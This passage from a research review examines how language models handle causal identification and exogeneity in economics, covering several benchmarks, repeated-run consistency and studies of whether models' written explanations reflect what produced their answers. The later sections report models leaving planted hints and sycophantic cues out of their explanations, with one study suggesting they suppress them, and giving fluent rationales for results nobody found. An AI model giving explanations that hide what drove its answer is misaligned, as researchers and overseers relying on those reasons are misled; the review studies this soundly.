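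Experts chose ten control variables and regarded two of them, the CD4 count at the start and earlier HIV treatment, as essential. Four models then chose their own variables in 100 runs each. The last column below shows how often the full analysis found the same patient subgroups with the model's variables as with the experts' variables.

| Model | Chose starting CD4 count | Chose earlier treatment | Reproduced the experts' subgroups |
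|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83% | 95% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 92% | 92% |

(Li and Wei also report a "joint recall", which they define as the share of runs that included both essential variables. The figures are really averages of the two columns. Qwen's is 59 percent, but it chose earlier treatment in only 27 percent of runs.)

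GPT-5.4 is the most reliable of the four. Li and Wei count a run as reproducing the subgroups only if it includes both essential variables, so GPT-5.4 must have chosen both in the same 92 runs and missed both in the other eight. If it had missed each variable independently, only about 85 runs would have included both, so something seems to have gone wrong with those eight runs as a whole.

Repeating the question works well against this kind of error. A researcher who runs GPT-5.4 once has an 8 percent chance of missing both essential variables. Taking the majority answer from three runs lowers the chance to about 2 percent.

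Repetition would help less with GPT-5.4's other weakness, choosing too many variables. On average, it found 88 percent of the experts' ten variables, but only 57 percent of its choices were on their list. It chose roughly 15 of the dataset's 24 candidates per run, including six or seven of the 14 that the experts had left out. Claude showed the same tendency more strongly on the Coronary Drug Project. Extra variables from before the treatment often do little harm, but those from after it can bias the result.

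### One idea under several names

Repeated runs are harder to compare when the model proposes its own variables instead of judging a fixed list. Han ran the two-step role-play prompt ten times in each setting and found 87 differently named candidates that the judge considered novel and at least moderately valid. Grouping names with similar meanings reduced the count to 47. In the fish market, for example, GPT-4o proposed "waste management costs", "waste disposal costs" and "waste management fees".

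A researcher who doesn't group different names for the same idea will overestimate how many ideas the model has. Even after grouping them, the researcher may read too much into an idea that keeps coming up, because ten runs of one model aren't ten independent opinions. Han warns that answers from different models can be correlated as well.

Grouping can also hide differences that matter for exogeneity. Han's method puts "technology costs" and "technology investment" in the same family. The price of a new freezer depends mostly on the manufacturer, so it may be unrelated to demand at one fish market and might be a usable instrument. A dealer who expects more customers will probably invest more in freezers, so investment is a bad instrument. The waste family has a similar problem, because a city may set the fee per ton while the dealer's total waste cost depends on how much fish is sold.

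### What agreement can't filter out

Trusting only the verdicts that a model repeats in every run filters out errors that appear in only some runs, but not errors that the model makes every time.

Suppose a model judges 100 candidate instruments, of which 50 are valid. Another 30 are invalid in a way the model consistently overlooks. For example, it may reason, as GPT-4 did, that library size is exogenous because students don't control it. The last 20 are also invalid, but the model's answers about them vary. The table shows how many candidates of each kind it would approve on average.

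| Candidates | Chance of approval in each run | Approved in one run | Approved in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 valid | 98% | 49 | 41 |
| 30 invalid, same mistake every time | 98% | 29 | 25 |
| 20 invalid, model undecided | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| Share of approved candidates that are valid | | 55% | 62% |

Requiring ten matching verdicts removes the undecided cases and raises the share of approved candidates that are valid from 55 to 62 percent. More runs won't raise it further. With a hundred runs, the model would unanimously approve about 7 valid candidates and 4 invalid ones, which is the same proportion. The model is as consistent about its 30 mistakes as it is about the valid instruments, so consistency can't separate them.

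Something like this seems to have happened with Claude and the Coronary Drug Project. Huntington-Klein and Murray give the share of unanimous answers with and without the 60 non-confounders, and the two figures imply that Claude's answers were unanimous for 39 of the 60 under the indirect method. That is 65 percent, which is also the lower end of the range for the share of rejected variables that Claude called confounders. Apparently, whenever Claude's answers about a non-confounder were unanimous, they contradicted the experts.

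Disagreement between runs is more informative, because contradictory answers to the same question can't both be right. If a model splits six to four over ten runs, at least four of its answers are wrong, whichever verdict is correct. GPT-4o split at least that evenly on 22.6 percent of variables, so at least 9 percent of its indirect verdicts were wrong. This minimum doesn't depend on the experts' lists being accurate.

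Disagreement also hints at where the errors are. Under the indirect method, GPT-4o's answers were unanimous on only 25 percent of the non-confounders, compared with 48 percent of the other variables.

Sometimes the runs disagree because the question leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. One run might treat "medication X" as a powerful drug and another as harmless, and each could be right under its own assumption. Comparing the two explanations would show the researcher which fact to add to the prompt. Reading the reasons this way, instead of counting the verdicts, is probably the best use of repeated runs.

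### Whether the experts are the ones in error

All the accuracy figures for the Coronary Drug Project rest on the assumption that the experts were right. Huntington-Klein and Murray acknowledge that they can't prove this, and that a model that departs from the experts' lists might be reasoning better than the experts did. They reply that the models' inconsistency makes this unlikely, since a model with better knowledge of confounders shouldn't change its answer when "not sure" moves to the top of the options. That is a good reply for the variables on which the models' answers changed, but it doesn't cover the 39 on which Claude's answer never did.

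Some of the 60 non-confounders look like confounders, including forgetfulness, shortness of breath at night and the number of cigarettes smoked per day. A forgetful heart patient misses pills, and his forgetfulness may also be a sign of worse health. The experts' own newest list includes cognitive status and cigarette smoking.

Huntington-Klein and Murray classed forgetfulness as a non-confounder because it was an expected side effect of the trial's drugs, but the men on placebo weren't taking those drugs. They also classed cigarettes per day as a non-confounder because the trial recorded it for only some participants. Incomplete data is a practical reason to leave a variable out of an analysis, but it is irrelevant to whether the variable affects both pill-taking and survival.

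The best evidence for the experts is that the mortality gap nearly vanished when Murray and Hernán controlled for the variables they had chosen. Murray worked on both later expert lists and on the test of the models, so it helps that this check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the check only tests a list as a whole, and its margins of error are wide. Controlling for a list can close the gap even if the list omits a real confounder, as long as another variable stands in for it, as cigarette smoking does for cigarettes per day.

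Mistakes in the lists probably don't explain most of the mismatch, though. Even if 20 of the 60 non-confounders were really confounders, and Claude labelled all 20 correctly in every run, it would still have called 19 of the other 40 confounders in every run. Those 40 would be variables like hair loss and short-sightedness. The indirect method's loose scoring rule may have caused more of these labels than the experts' mistakes did.

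A rerun could settle much of this by telling the models that the patients had survived heart attacks and were taking a placebo, dropping the doubtful non-confounders, and counting a variable only if the model identifies it as a common cause. Huntington-Klein and Murray wrote their code so that others could easily adapt it to newer models.

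## Benchmarks that score the whole research design

The Coronary Drug Project and HIV tests scored a model's choice of variables for one study. A researcher who hands over a whole study also needs the model to decide which groups to compare, which variables to hold fixed and whether to use an instrument at all. Most of those choices involve a claim about exogeneity, and several newer benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with reference answers) score the choices together.

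Estimating a causal effect involves identification, the argument that the data can reveal the effect under stated assumptions, and estimation, the calculation that follows. A benchmark that scores only the final number can't show which one went wrong. Suppose two models estimate how price affects sales at the Fulton fish market. One chooses storms as an instrument, but a coding error makes it run an ordinary regression instead. The other wrongly treats price as exogenous and runs the ordinary regression on purpose. Both report −0.54. Correcting one line of code would fix the first model's answer, but the second would need a different identification argument.

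*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) therefore scores the two parts separately. The benchmark, built at Stanford, has 174 questions about 139 real datasets from 73 political science papers and three causal inference textbooks.

### What the model has to fill in

For each question, the model gets the data and a description of the study. It returns an estimate with a standard error, plus a design form that names the strategy, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate (for example, the average effect on everyone, or only on people whose behaviour the instrument changes). Most strategies also have their own fields.

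- Instrumental variables (22 questions): the model names the instrument and states whether it is a randomised encouragement to take the treatment.
- Difference-in-differences (67 questions): this design compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one, assuming that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. The model names the columns that record time and group.
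- Regression discontinuity (44 questions): this design compares cases just above and just below a threshold that decides who gets the treatment, such as candidates who barely won and barely lost. The model gives the threshold and the variable it applies to.
- Conditional exogeneity (40 questions): this design treats the treatment as exogenous once certain recorded variables are held fixed, so the list of controls carries the whole argument.
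- Randomised trial (1 question).

One question, based on Coppock and Green's study of whether voting is a habit, is how voting in a November 2007 election affected voting in a January 2008 primary. People who follow politics tend to vote in both, so the November vote is endogenous. But experimenters had sent mailings to some households at random, and the reference answer uses the mailings as the instrument. The wording helps a lot, because the question is about people "whose November 2007 turnout is changed by the study's experimental encouragement", which anyone trained in the field would recognise as a description of an instrument.

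A form passes only if every field is right. For the controls, Sawarni and colleagues accept any list that includes a minimum necessary set and leaves out variables that would bias the estimate, such as those the treatment may have changed. They don't score any rationale, and the evaluator ignores the model's explanation of its code. Naming the mailings therefore earns the same credit whether the model reasoned about exclusion or just recalled the published study, as may have happened in Sheth and colleagues' test with accepted instruments.

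### GPT-5.3's results

Sawarni and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and let it run Python code on the data. The last column below shows how far its typical estimate was from the reference estimate.

| Design | Questions | Right strategy | Whole form right | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variables | 22 | 19 (86.4%) | 8 (36.4%) | 50.1% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 42 (95.5%) | 5 (11.4%) | 21.0% |
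| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 63 (94.0%) | 40 (59.7%) | 9.7% |
| Conditional exogeneity | 40 | 16 (40.0%) | 12 (30.0%) | 4.0% |
| Randomised trial | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 0.0% |
| All | 174 | 141 (81.0%) | 66 (37.9%) | 13.5% |

GPT-5.3 usually recognised the kind of study but rarely got every detail right. On the instrument questions, it named the right strategy in 19 of 22 cases and completed the whole form correctly in 8. Half of its estimates on these questions were off by about 50 percent or more. For a reference effect of 10 percentage points, that would mean an answer of about 5 or lower, or 15 or higher.

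With only 22 questions, 8 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 20 to 57 percent. The large errors also don't necessarily mean that GPT-5.3 reasoned worst about instruments, because a minor change in the analysis can move the estimate a long way when an instrument is weak.

### The missed sister

One failure involves Healy and Malhotra's study of whether growing up with sisters changes men's views on gender roles. The treatment is the share of a man's siblings who are female. GPT-5.3 correctly named the treatment and outcome but missed the instrument, which was a column in the dataset. It instead treated the share of sisters as exogenous given the controls.

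This assumption has some basis, since parents don't choose a baby's sex, but they do choose when to stop having children. If a couple has children until they get a boy and then stops, that boy has only sisters, and parents who want a son that much may also hold traditional views and pass them on. Controlling for the number of siblings doesn't solve this, because among men with two siblings, those from such families have two sisters, while the others have one on average.

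The reference design uses the sex of the next-younger sibling as the instrument and controls for the number of siblings. The sex of the next child is close to random whatever the parents hoped for, so independence is plausible. Exclusion is more debatable because, as Sawarni and colleagues note, the design assumes that this sibling matters only through the overall mix of brothers and sisters. But a boy might learn more about how housework is divided from a sister two years younger than from one who left home when he was six.

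A good rationale would cover both points, but the form has no field for either. GPT-5.3 would have passed by entering the right column names, even without addressing parents who wanted a son.

### A trial inferred from one word

GPT-5.3 made its most frequent strategy error on 24 questions about how specialist home visits affect young children's cognitive development. The reference strategy is conditional exogeneity with 25 controls, including birth weight and the mother's education. GPT-5.3 called the study a randomised trial, although the description did not mention random assignment.

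That is the strongest claim of exogeneity a researcher can make. It implies that families who got the visits were the same on average as those who didn't, so there would be nothing to control for. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the questions misled the model. In causal inference, "treatment assignment" can mean who got the treatment, whether by lottery or by a doctor's choice.

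Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.3 matched the variables to descriptions of the original trial in its training data. The data come from a real randomised trial, the Infant Health and Development Program, which offered home visits and child care to premature babies in the 1980s. Jennifer Hill later turned the trial data into an observational dataset by dropping the treated children of non-white mothers, which left two groups that were no longer comparable. GPT-5.3's answer would still be wrong for these data, but the error would come from applying facts about the trial to the altered dataset, not from misreading the word "assignment". Asking the same questions without that word would help to separate the two explanations.

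Either way, the 24 errors are close to a single repeated mistake. Without those questions, GPT-5.3's score for strategy rises from 81 to 94 percent, and its score for the whole form from 38 to 44 percent.

### How much of the gap concerns exogeneity

On 75 questions, GPT-5.3 chose the right strategy but did not get the whole form right. Regression discontinuity accounts for 37 of them, mostly because GPT-5.3 misnamed the estimand. In 28 discontinuity questions, it answered "local average treatment effect", which in this benchmark means the effect on people whose treatment an instrument changes. The reference label is "conditional average treatment effect", the average effect among cases at the threshold.

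In a study of Japanese elections, for example, the estimand is the effect of incumbency for candidates near the winning margin. The two labels mean different things, but researchers often call the effect at a threshold "local" too, and the choice of label doesn't change which candidates the analysis compares. If those 28 answers contained no other errors, accepting the label would raise the overall pass rate from 37.9 to 54.0 percent.

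Errors in the controls have more to do with exogeneity. In two questions about whether gender quotas in parliaments affect public health spending, GPT-5.3 listed no controls, whereas the reference requires five earlier characteristics of each country, including measures of democracy, aid and trade. Using no controls implies that spending in countries with and without quotas would have followed parallel trends if no quotas had been adopted. But a country that is becoming more democratic might well adopt a quota and spend more on health at the same time.

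By a rough estimate from the paper's error counts, between 23 and 35 of the 75 questions in the gap involved wrong controls or a wrong instrument. The range is wide because many forms had several errors and the paper doesn't give every combination. So roughly a third to a half of the gap concerns exogeneity, if the term includes the assumption of parallel trends.

The gap leaves out the most direct errors about exogeneity, because those led GPT-5.3 to the wrong strategy. It chose the wrong strategy on 33 questions, and on 31 of them it assumed more exogeneity than the reference did. On 24 of the 31, it treated the home-visit data as coming from a randomised trial. On the other seven, it relied on controls alone where the reference used an instrument or a difference-in-differences design. Those seven include all three instrument questions on which it got the strategy wrong.

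Sawarni and colleagues accept only one reference specification per question, though they acknowledge that others may be reasonable. A careful economist could reject the sibling instrument because they doubt the exclusion restriction, and would fail that question too.

### Good estimates from wrong specifications

GPT-5.3's estimate fell within the reference's 95 percent confidence interval on 145 of the 174 questions, but its form was fully correct on only 66. At least 79 of the 108 wrong forms therefore came with an acceptable estimate.

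Some of those errors, such as a wrong label for the estimand, needn't affect the calculation. In other cases GPT-5.3 used a different but plausible approach and got a similar number, or the interval was wide enough to include a poor estimate. The two scores can differ widely, as the home-visit questions show. GPT-5.3 named the right strategy on only 16 of the 40 conditional exogeneity questions, yet half of its estimates there were within about 4 percent of the reference. So at least four of the answers that wrongly described a randomised trial must have been that close.

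Sawarni and colleagues report that GPT-5.3 left the controls empty when it called the study a trial. But only 20 of the conditional exogeneity questions had an error in the controls, so at least four of the 24 such answers must have listed adequate controls. In those cases the model could have made the right adjustment while giving a false reason why the comparison was valid.

### Stated assumptions and ready-made stories

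*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to scoring reasons. Models design studies of real policies, based on 744 published papers, and must list each design's critical assumptions, such as exclusion. An automated grader compares each design with a reference design that experts have checked. The best single model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 overall and chose the right statistical model 49.3 percent of the time. But a model could list exclusion as an assumption for storms, library size and chicken prices alike without defending it for any of them.

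Newer models do very well when someone else has already settled what is exogenous. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) invent scenarios and generate matching data. In one, farmers get a subsidy for irrigation, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Subsoil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has recorded it. In the story, the subsidy is connected with the soil only through irrigation, so it can serve as an instrument. In other scenarios no method can recover the effect, and the model should decline to answer.

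GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1 percent of the tasks with a right-or-wrong result, GPT-5.5 passed 81.0 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6 percent, though safety refusals lowered its score. GPT-6 Astra's result is good evidence that it can work out the consequences of a causal story. But a researcher studying real farms would still have to ask whether the government pays larger subsidies where the soil is poor, a question the invented story removes. The benchmark also scores only the answers, not the rationales.

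### Predicting the sign of published effects

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests a different skill, predicting the direction of an effect. It contains 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Each entry gives a treatment, an outcome, a description of the setting and the published result, which can be positive, negative, not significant or mixed. The current version covers 19 models, and the best predict about 84 percent of results correctly from the setting alone.

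A model can do this without assessing exogeneity. It might correctly predict that a minimum wage law reduced employment in a particular state, even if it could not explain how researchers separated the law's effect from a recession's. Lee and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of prediction "rather than causal identification".

In a harder task, the models first see a related finding from another setting. Their average accuracy is 74.75 percent, but copying the sign of the related finding would score 70.12 percent. The informative cases are the 124 pairs, out of 415, in which the two studies reached different results. Accuracy on those falls to 44.27 percent, compared with 55.81 percent when the models don't see the related finding. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than average, with 80.6 percent.

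Researchers who ask a model about instruments may face a similar problem. An instrument that was valid in one country can be invalid in another, and a model might approve it too readily if the prompt mentions the earlier success. EconCausal doesn't test this directly.

The models were also poor at predicting that a study had found no significant effect, averaging 19.16 percent accuracy on such cases. This could matter for exclusion, which is a claim that a direct effect is absent. The connection is loose, though. A result can fail to reach significance because the sample was small, and a model may have learned that leading journals mostly publish nonzero effects.

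### What the unscored explanations contain

Models tested on EconCausal are prompted to give a short explanation, but it doesn't count toward the accuracy score. Lee and colleagues separately used GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, to check some of the explanations from five models for five kinds of error, none of which concerns exogeneity. When a model had seen a related finding and predicted wrongly, the most common error, found in 26.1 percent of cases, was applying that finding without considering how the settings differed. In another 17.5 percent, the explanation made unsupported claims about the study.

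The five error rates add up to about 71 percent, so GPT-6 Luna flagged no errors in at least 29 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions, and in more than that if some explanations had several kinds of error. Some of these unflagged explanations may have been sensible arguments about studies with surprising results, while others may have had flaws that GPT-6 Luna missed.

The paper also quotes three explanations by GPT-5.2 of how government spending affects output. In one, GPT-5.2 wrote that a spending expansion "is typically identified as an exogenous positive fiscal shock" in certain statistical designs. This describes what researchers usually assume but doesn't explain why the spending in question was unrelated to the state of the economy. One of those designs uses spending that forecasters hadn't expected, but unexpected spending can still be endogenous, just as unexpected central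 bank decisions can. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted a positive effect, so the weak argument didn't lower its score.

In another of the three, which is more worrying, Lee and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a related study with its result reversed, so that government spending appeared to reduce output. GPT-5.2 still correctly predicted a positive effect in the new setting, but it attributed the reversed result to the monetary and fiscal policies assumed in the related study. The benchmark scored this answer as correct, even though it included a fluent economic explanation for a result that nobody had found.

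### Errors that lean one way

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, the same group (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used EconCausal to check whether models' mistakes have a political direction. They picked out 1,056 findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. The effect of a minimum wage on employment is one example. Four language models assigned each side's expected result, and two economists who reviewed a sample accepted more than 93 percent of the classifications.

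In 878 of these cases, the published result matched one side's expectation. Of the 20 models tested, 17 were more accurate when the result matched the interventionist expectation. The average difference was 8.5 percentage points for closed models, such as OpenAI's, and 14.2 points for models with downloadable weights. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did slightly better on results that favoured the market view.

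The difference may reflect how often each side was right rather than ideology. Interventionist expectations were correct in 57.7 percent of the 878 cases, and a model that had learned this pattern from the literature would favor interventionist results when guessing. Suppose it can answer half the questions correctly and guesses on the rest, choosing the interventionist result 57.7 percent of the time. It would get 78.9 percent of the interventionist cases right and 71.1 percent of the market ones, a difference of 7.7 points. That is close to the figure for closed models. The 14.2-point difference is harder to explain this way, because a model would have to guess on almost every question.

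Harder questions on the market side don't seem to be the main cause either. When Lee and colleagues matched the two sides by topic and by a model's rating of difficulty, the average difference across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

The prompt asks for reasoning, but the study again scores only the predicted sign, so it can't show whether this kind of lean affects judgements about exogeneity. It could, if a model objects more to a design when the result contradicts its prediction. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same design twice, with opposite results, and comparing its objections.

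### Points for naming the confounder

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, do score part of the written reasoning. Their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 75 questions on simulated data, covering 15 common difficulties in causal inference. The marking schemes award points for steps such as identifying a confounder, justifying a method and stating assumptions. GPT-4o marked the answers. Three statistics students also marked 150 of them, and GPT-4o's scores differed from theirs by an average of 11 percent of the available points.

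The ten models are old by now. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 40.72 percent of the points when it answered directly and 43.03 percent when it could run code. Its direct score fell from 60.72 percent on the easiest questions, which often named the confounder or the pitfall, to 17.75 percent on the hardest, which gave no hints. Part of that fall may be due to the marking. A model asked only whether a drug works may not list its assumptions, because the question doesn't request them, and it loses points even if its reasoning took them into account.

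In a separate demonstration, Du and colleagues gave models data on a drink's health effects and changed only the brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial when its name was "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time, regardless of the name or the data.

All the confounders in these tests were in the data available to the models. Du and colleagues leave instruments and hidden confounders to future work, so even this benchmark doesn't score a model's reasons for claiming exogeneity when data can't confirm it.

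## Whether the explanation reflects what produced the answer

Du and colleagues could reverse GPT-4o's verdict on a drink by changing only its brand name. An explanation that discussed only the data would have been unfaithful, because it would have left out what decided the answer. In most tests of faithfulness, the researcher likewise changes something that shouldn't matter, sees whether the answer changes, and checks whether the model mentions the change in its explanation.

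Faithfulness matters most when an economist has a model screen 500 candidate instruments. Nobody will read every argument, so the economist is relying on the model to apply the reasons it gives. A faithful rationale can still be unsound, as in the made-up example where a model approved storms because fish prices cannot change the weather.

Most of the experiments below use exam questions or technical faults with known answers, and none is about exogeneity, so they are evidence about how models explain themselves in general.

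### Planted hints

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who slipped biasing cues into prompts. Some prompts attributed an answer to an expert, and others included worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed. The effect varied a lot from task to task.

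In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The explanations that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't a sign of a complete one. When further training led a model to use hints more often, it still mentioned them in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

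Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or 29 percent of the hinted runs. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

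Models least often acknowledged two kinds of hint that a researcher could easily give by accident. They acknowledged 35.5 percent of "consistency" hints, which show the model an answer it supposedly gave earlier, and 53.9 percent of "sycophancy" hints, which suggest the answer that somebody else favours. An economist who writes "I'm planning to use storms as my instrument. Are they exogenous?" has given a sycophancy hint. If the model agrees and gives reasons about boats and waves, it may have left out the main cause of its answer.

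A researcher who reads only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. Some of the gap may instead arise because final answers tend to be shorter and because a model can discuss a hint in its reasoning without attributing its answer to the hint.

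The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on the scoring method. Young reports that three automated methods of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, and that on sycophancy hints some of them agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.06). Scoring differences could explain a ten-point gap between models, but not the 50-point gap between the best and worst.

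A high score also covers only the influences that the experimenter planted. A model's explanations could mention every hint and still omit a tendency to treat anything a student can't control as exogenous.

### Removing what the explanation relies on

The opposite test changes the facts that an explanation cites, because the model's answer should depend on them. In the invented fish market where buyers order by telephone from inland towns, a researcher could delete that detail, say instead that half the customers walk to the quayside, and ask again. If the model still approves storms as an instrument, the telephone orders weren't what produced its answer.

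The result can depend on how the researcher removes words. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests explanations that consist of highlighted words. In one example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". The test keeps only the highlighted words and measures how much of the model's confidence survives, then repeats this with random words. The highlighted pair beat 92 percent of the random selections when the test deleted the other words, but only 68 percent when it replaced them with words from unrelated reviews.

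The disagreement was sometimes much larger. For Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, highlighted words beat random ones 86.4 percent of the time with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement. The same explanations therefore look faithful with deletion but worse than random with replacement. In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching methods changed whether the result met the threshold for any evidence of faithfulness.

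They also compared the highlighted words with the words people had marked as important. The overlap had no detectable correlation with faithfulness, so an explanation that looks right to a human reader wasn't any more likely to reflect what the model used. These were small models, and highlighted words are much simpler than a prose argument about an instrument. But prose gives the experimenter even more choices about what to remove and what to replace it with.

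### An economics exam with an irrelevant passage

In the hint experiments, the written reasons can look fine while something else determines the answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, studied a case where the reasoning itself goes wrong. The experiment used 60 graduate microeconomics problems on topics such as monopoly, labour supply and bargaining. Each problem had one verified answer and a worked solution.

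Akimitsu wrote two versions of each problem, one with a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The problems are private to keep them out of training data, so this example is invented. The model is given a monopolist's demand curve and cost per unit, and has to find the most profitable price. The red herring is that the firm spent $2 million on its factory last year. That money is gone whatever price the firm charges, so the answer stays the same.

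Akimitsu then asked each version with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation," which made four versions of each problem. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, giving 45,402 scored responses. Another model, Grok 4.3, graded them, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6 percent of a sample.

The models got 58.7 percent of answers right without the red herring, and adding it lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points. The next table covers the versions that asked for an explanation.

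| Share of responses | Without red herring | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Explanation present | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The models kept writing explanations, and their answers usually followed from them. With the red herring, 50.9 percent of answers were wrong, but the answer failed to follow from the reasoning in only 15.4 percent of responses. So at least 35 percent of all responses, or about seven in ten of the wrong ones, gave a wrong answer that followed from the stated reasoning. Checking that an explanation exists and is coherent would not have caught these errors.

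Akimitsu concludes that the models were faithfully reporting reasoning that the red herring had diverted. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A model that guessed an answer and then wrote a derivation to fit would also have scored as coherent. Better evidence is that asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points, with or without the red herring. This suggests that the written steps helped produce the answers and weren't just added afterwards.

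Correct reasoning fell by 12 points, almost as much as correct answers, which fell by 13. The mistake was usually in the text, so a reader could have found it by checking each step against the worked solution. A claim of exogeneity has no worked solution, so the reader would need to know enough about the market to spot the bad step.

Reasoning models got more answers right overall but were no better protected. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance. With the red herring, models without a reasoning mode repeated the same wrong answer more often across the five attempts, while reasoning models gave more varied answers.

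That difference is statistically clear but small. Akimitsu's consistency score drops by 0.2 each time a model changes its answer from one wave to the next. The red herring lowered the score by 0.015 for reasoning models, or about one extra change for every 13 sets of five answers. It raised the score by about 0.017 for models without a reasoning mode, of which there were only five. Repeating a question to a reasoning model is therefore slightly more likely to expose this kind of error, but it usually won't.

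The models' difficulty ratings didn't help either. In a separate exercise, the models rated the versions with a red herring as slightly easier than the clean ones, by 0.18 points on a ten-point scale, though that difference could be due to chance. The red herring lowered accuracy most on the problems the models had rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points on those rated hardest. Part of that gap arises because a model that never solves a hard problem can't do worse on it.

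### Grading the reasons separately

A correct answer can come with a bad reason, as GPT-4's reasons for compulsory schooling laws and farmers' credit suggest. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether models notice this. They asked ten models to answer a question correctly but explain the answer wrongly, without revealing the mistake. They then showed each model its own response and asked whether the response combined a correct answer with incorrect reasoning.

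On average, the models answered yes 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o answered yes every time, Gemini 3 Pro 95 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 67 percent and GPT-5 47 percent. They did worse when the reasoning was incomplete instead of wrong, as in Mancoridis and Hitzig's example that 11 is prime because it isn't divisible by 2 or 3. The models recognised their own incomplete reasons as incomplete only 46 percent of the time when shown them.

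This result is the closest to the problem with GPT-4's instruments, because GPT-4's reasons for them often skip a step too. Its reason for library size, for example, was that it is "determined by the institution's funding and priorities". A model that has learned the missing step may treat the explanation as if it included that step. This is harmless for the number 11, where the missing step is true, but the reason for library size assumes that well-funded colleges don't attract abler students, which is probably false.

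The scores don't cleanly measure the ability to detect bad reasons, though. Nobody checked whether the reasons were flawed, so GPT-5's score of 47 percent could mean it missed its own errors or had failed to write flawed reasons. The consistent answer was also always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100 percent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to agree.

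They also found that the more self-consistent models reproduced more of a set of clinician-validated medical mistakes. This relationship held only between models, and self-consistency didn't predict which topics a given model would get wrong. Still, the finding is a reason not to choose a model to review instruments on the grounds that it reliably approves its own work.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) graded reasoning about causes directly. Six models with downloadable weights received the alerts from a faulty cloud computing system and a map of how its parts depend on each other. The models had to give three ranked diagnoses with reasons, each naming the failed part and the type of fault. They did poorly across 48,000 runs. The best model's first diagnosis was right 31 percent of the time on the easier of two systems and under 4 percent on the harder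 one.

The researchers listed 16 reasoning failures, and GPT-5 checked 3,073 of the records for them. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its gradings, with a kappa of 0.92. The average record contained about five failures. An econometrician would recognize some of them, such as blaming the part that shows a symptom instead of the part that caused it.

Four failures were most clearly linked to wrong diagnoses: fixing on one explanation too early, repeating the same steps without progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, and not revising a claim after contrary evidence. Correct diagnoses were at least 15 percentage points less common when one of these was present. Cunningham's Cosmos showed something similar to the fourth failure when it called an objection to using chicken prices as an instrument an excellent point but kept the instrument.

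Flaws in the written reasoning predicted errors in the diagnosis, which they shouldn't if the two were unrelated. This is some evidence that the text reflects how the models reached their answers, but it is weak, because a difficult fault could cause both muddled reasoning and a wrong diagnosis.

Oddly, runs in which a diagnosis had too little evidence were more likely to be correct. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring, which counted a run as correct if any of its three diagnoses was right and as flawed if any was poorly supported. When a model gave its first diagnosis with confidence, the other two were often poorly supported. Anyone grading a list of proposed instruments should match each reason to its own variable to avoid this problem.

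### What GPT-4 said about its sources

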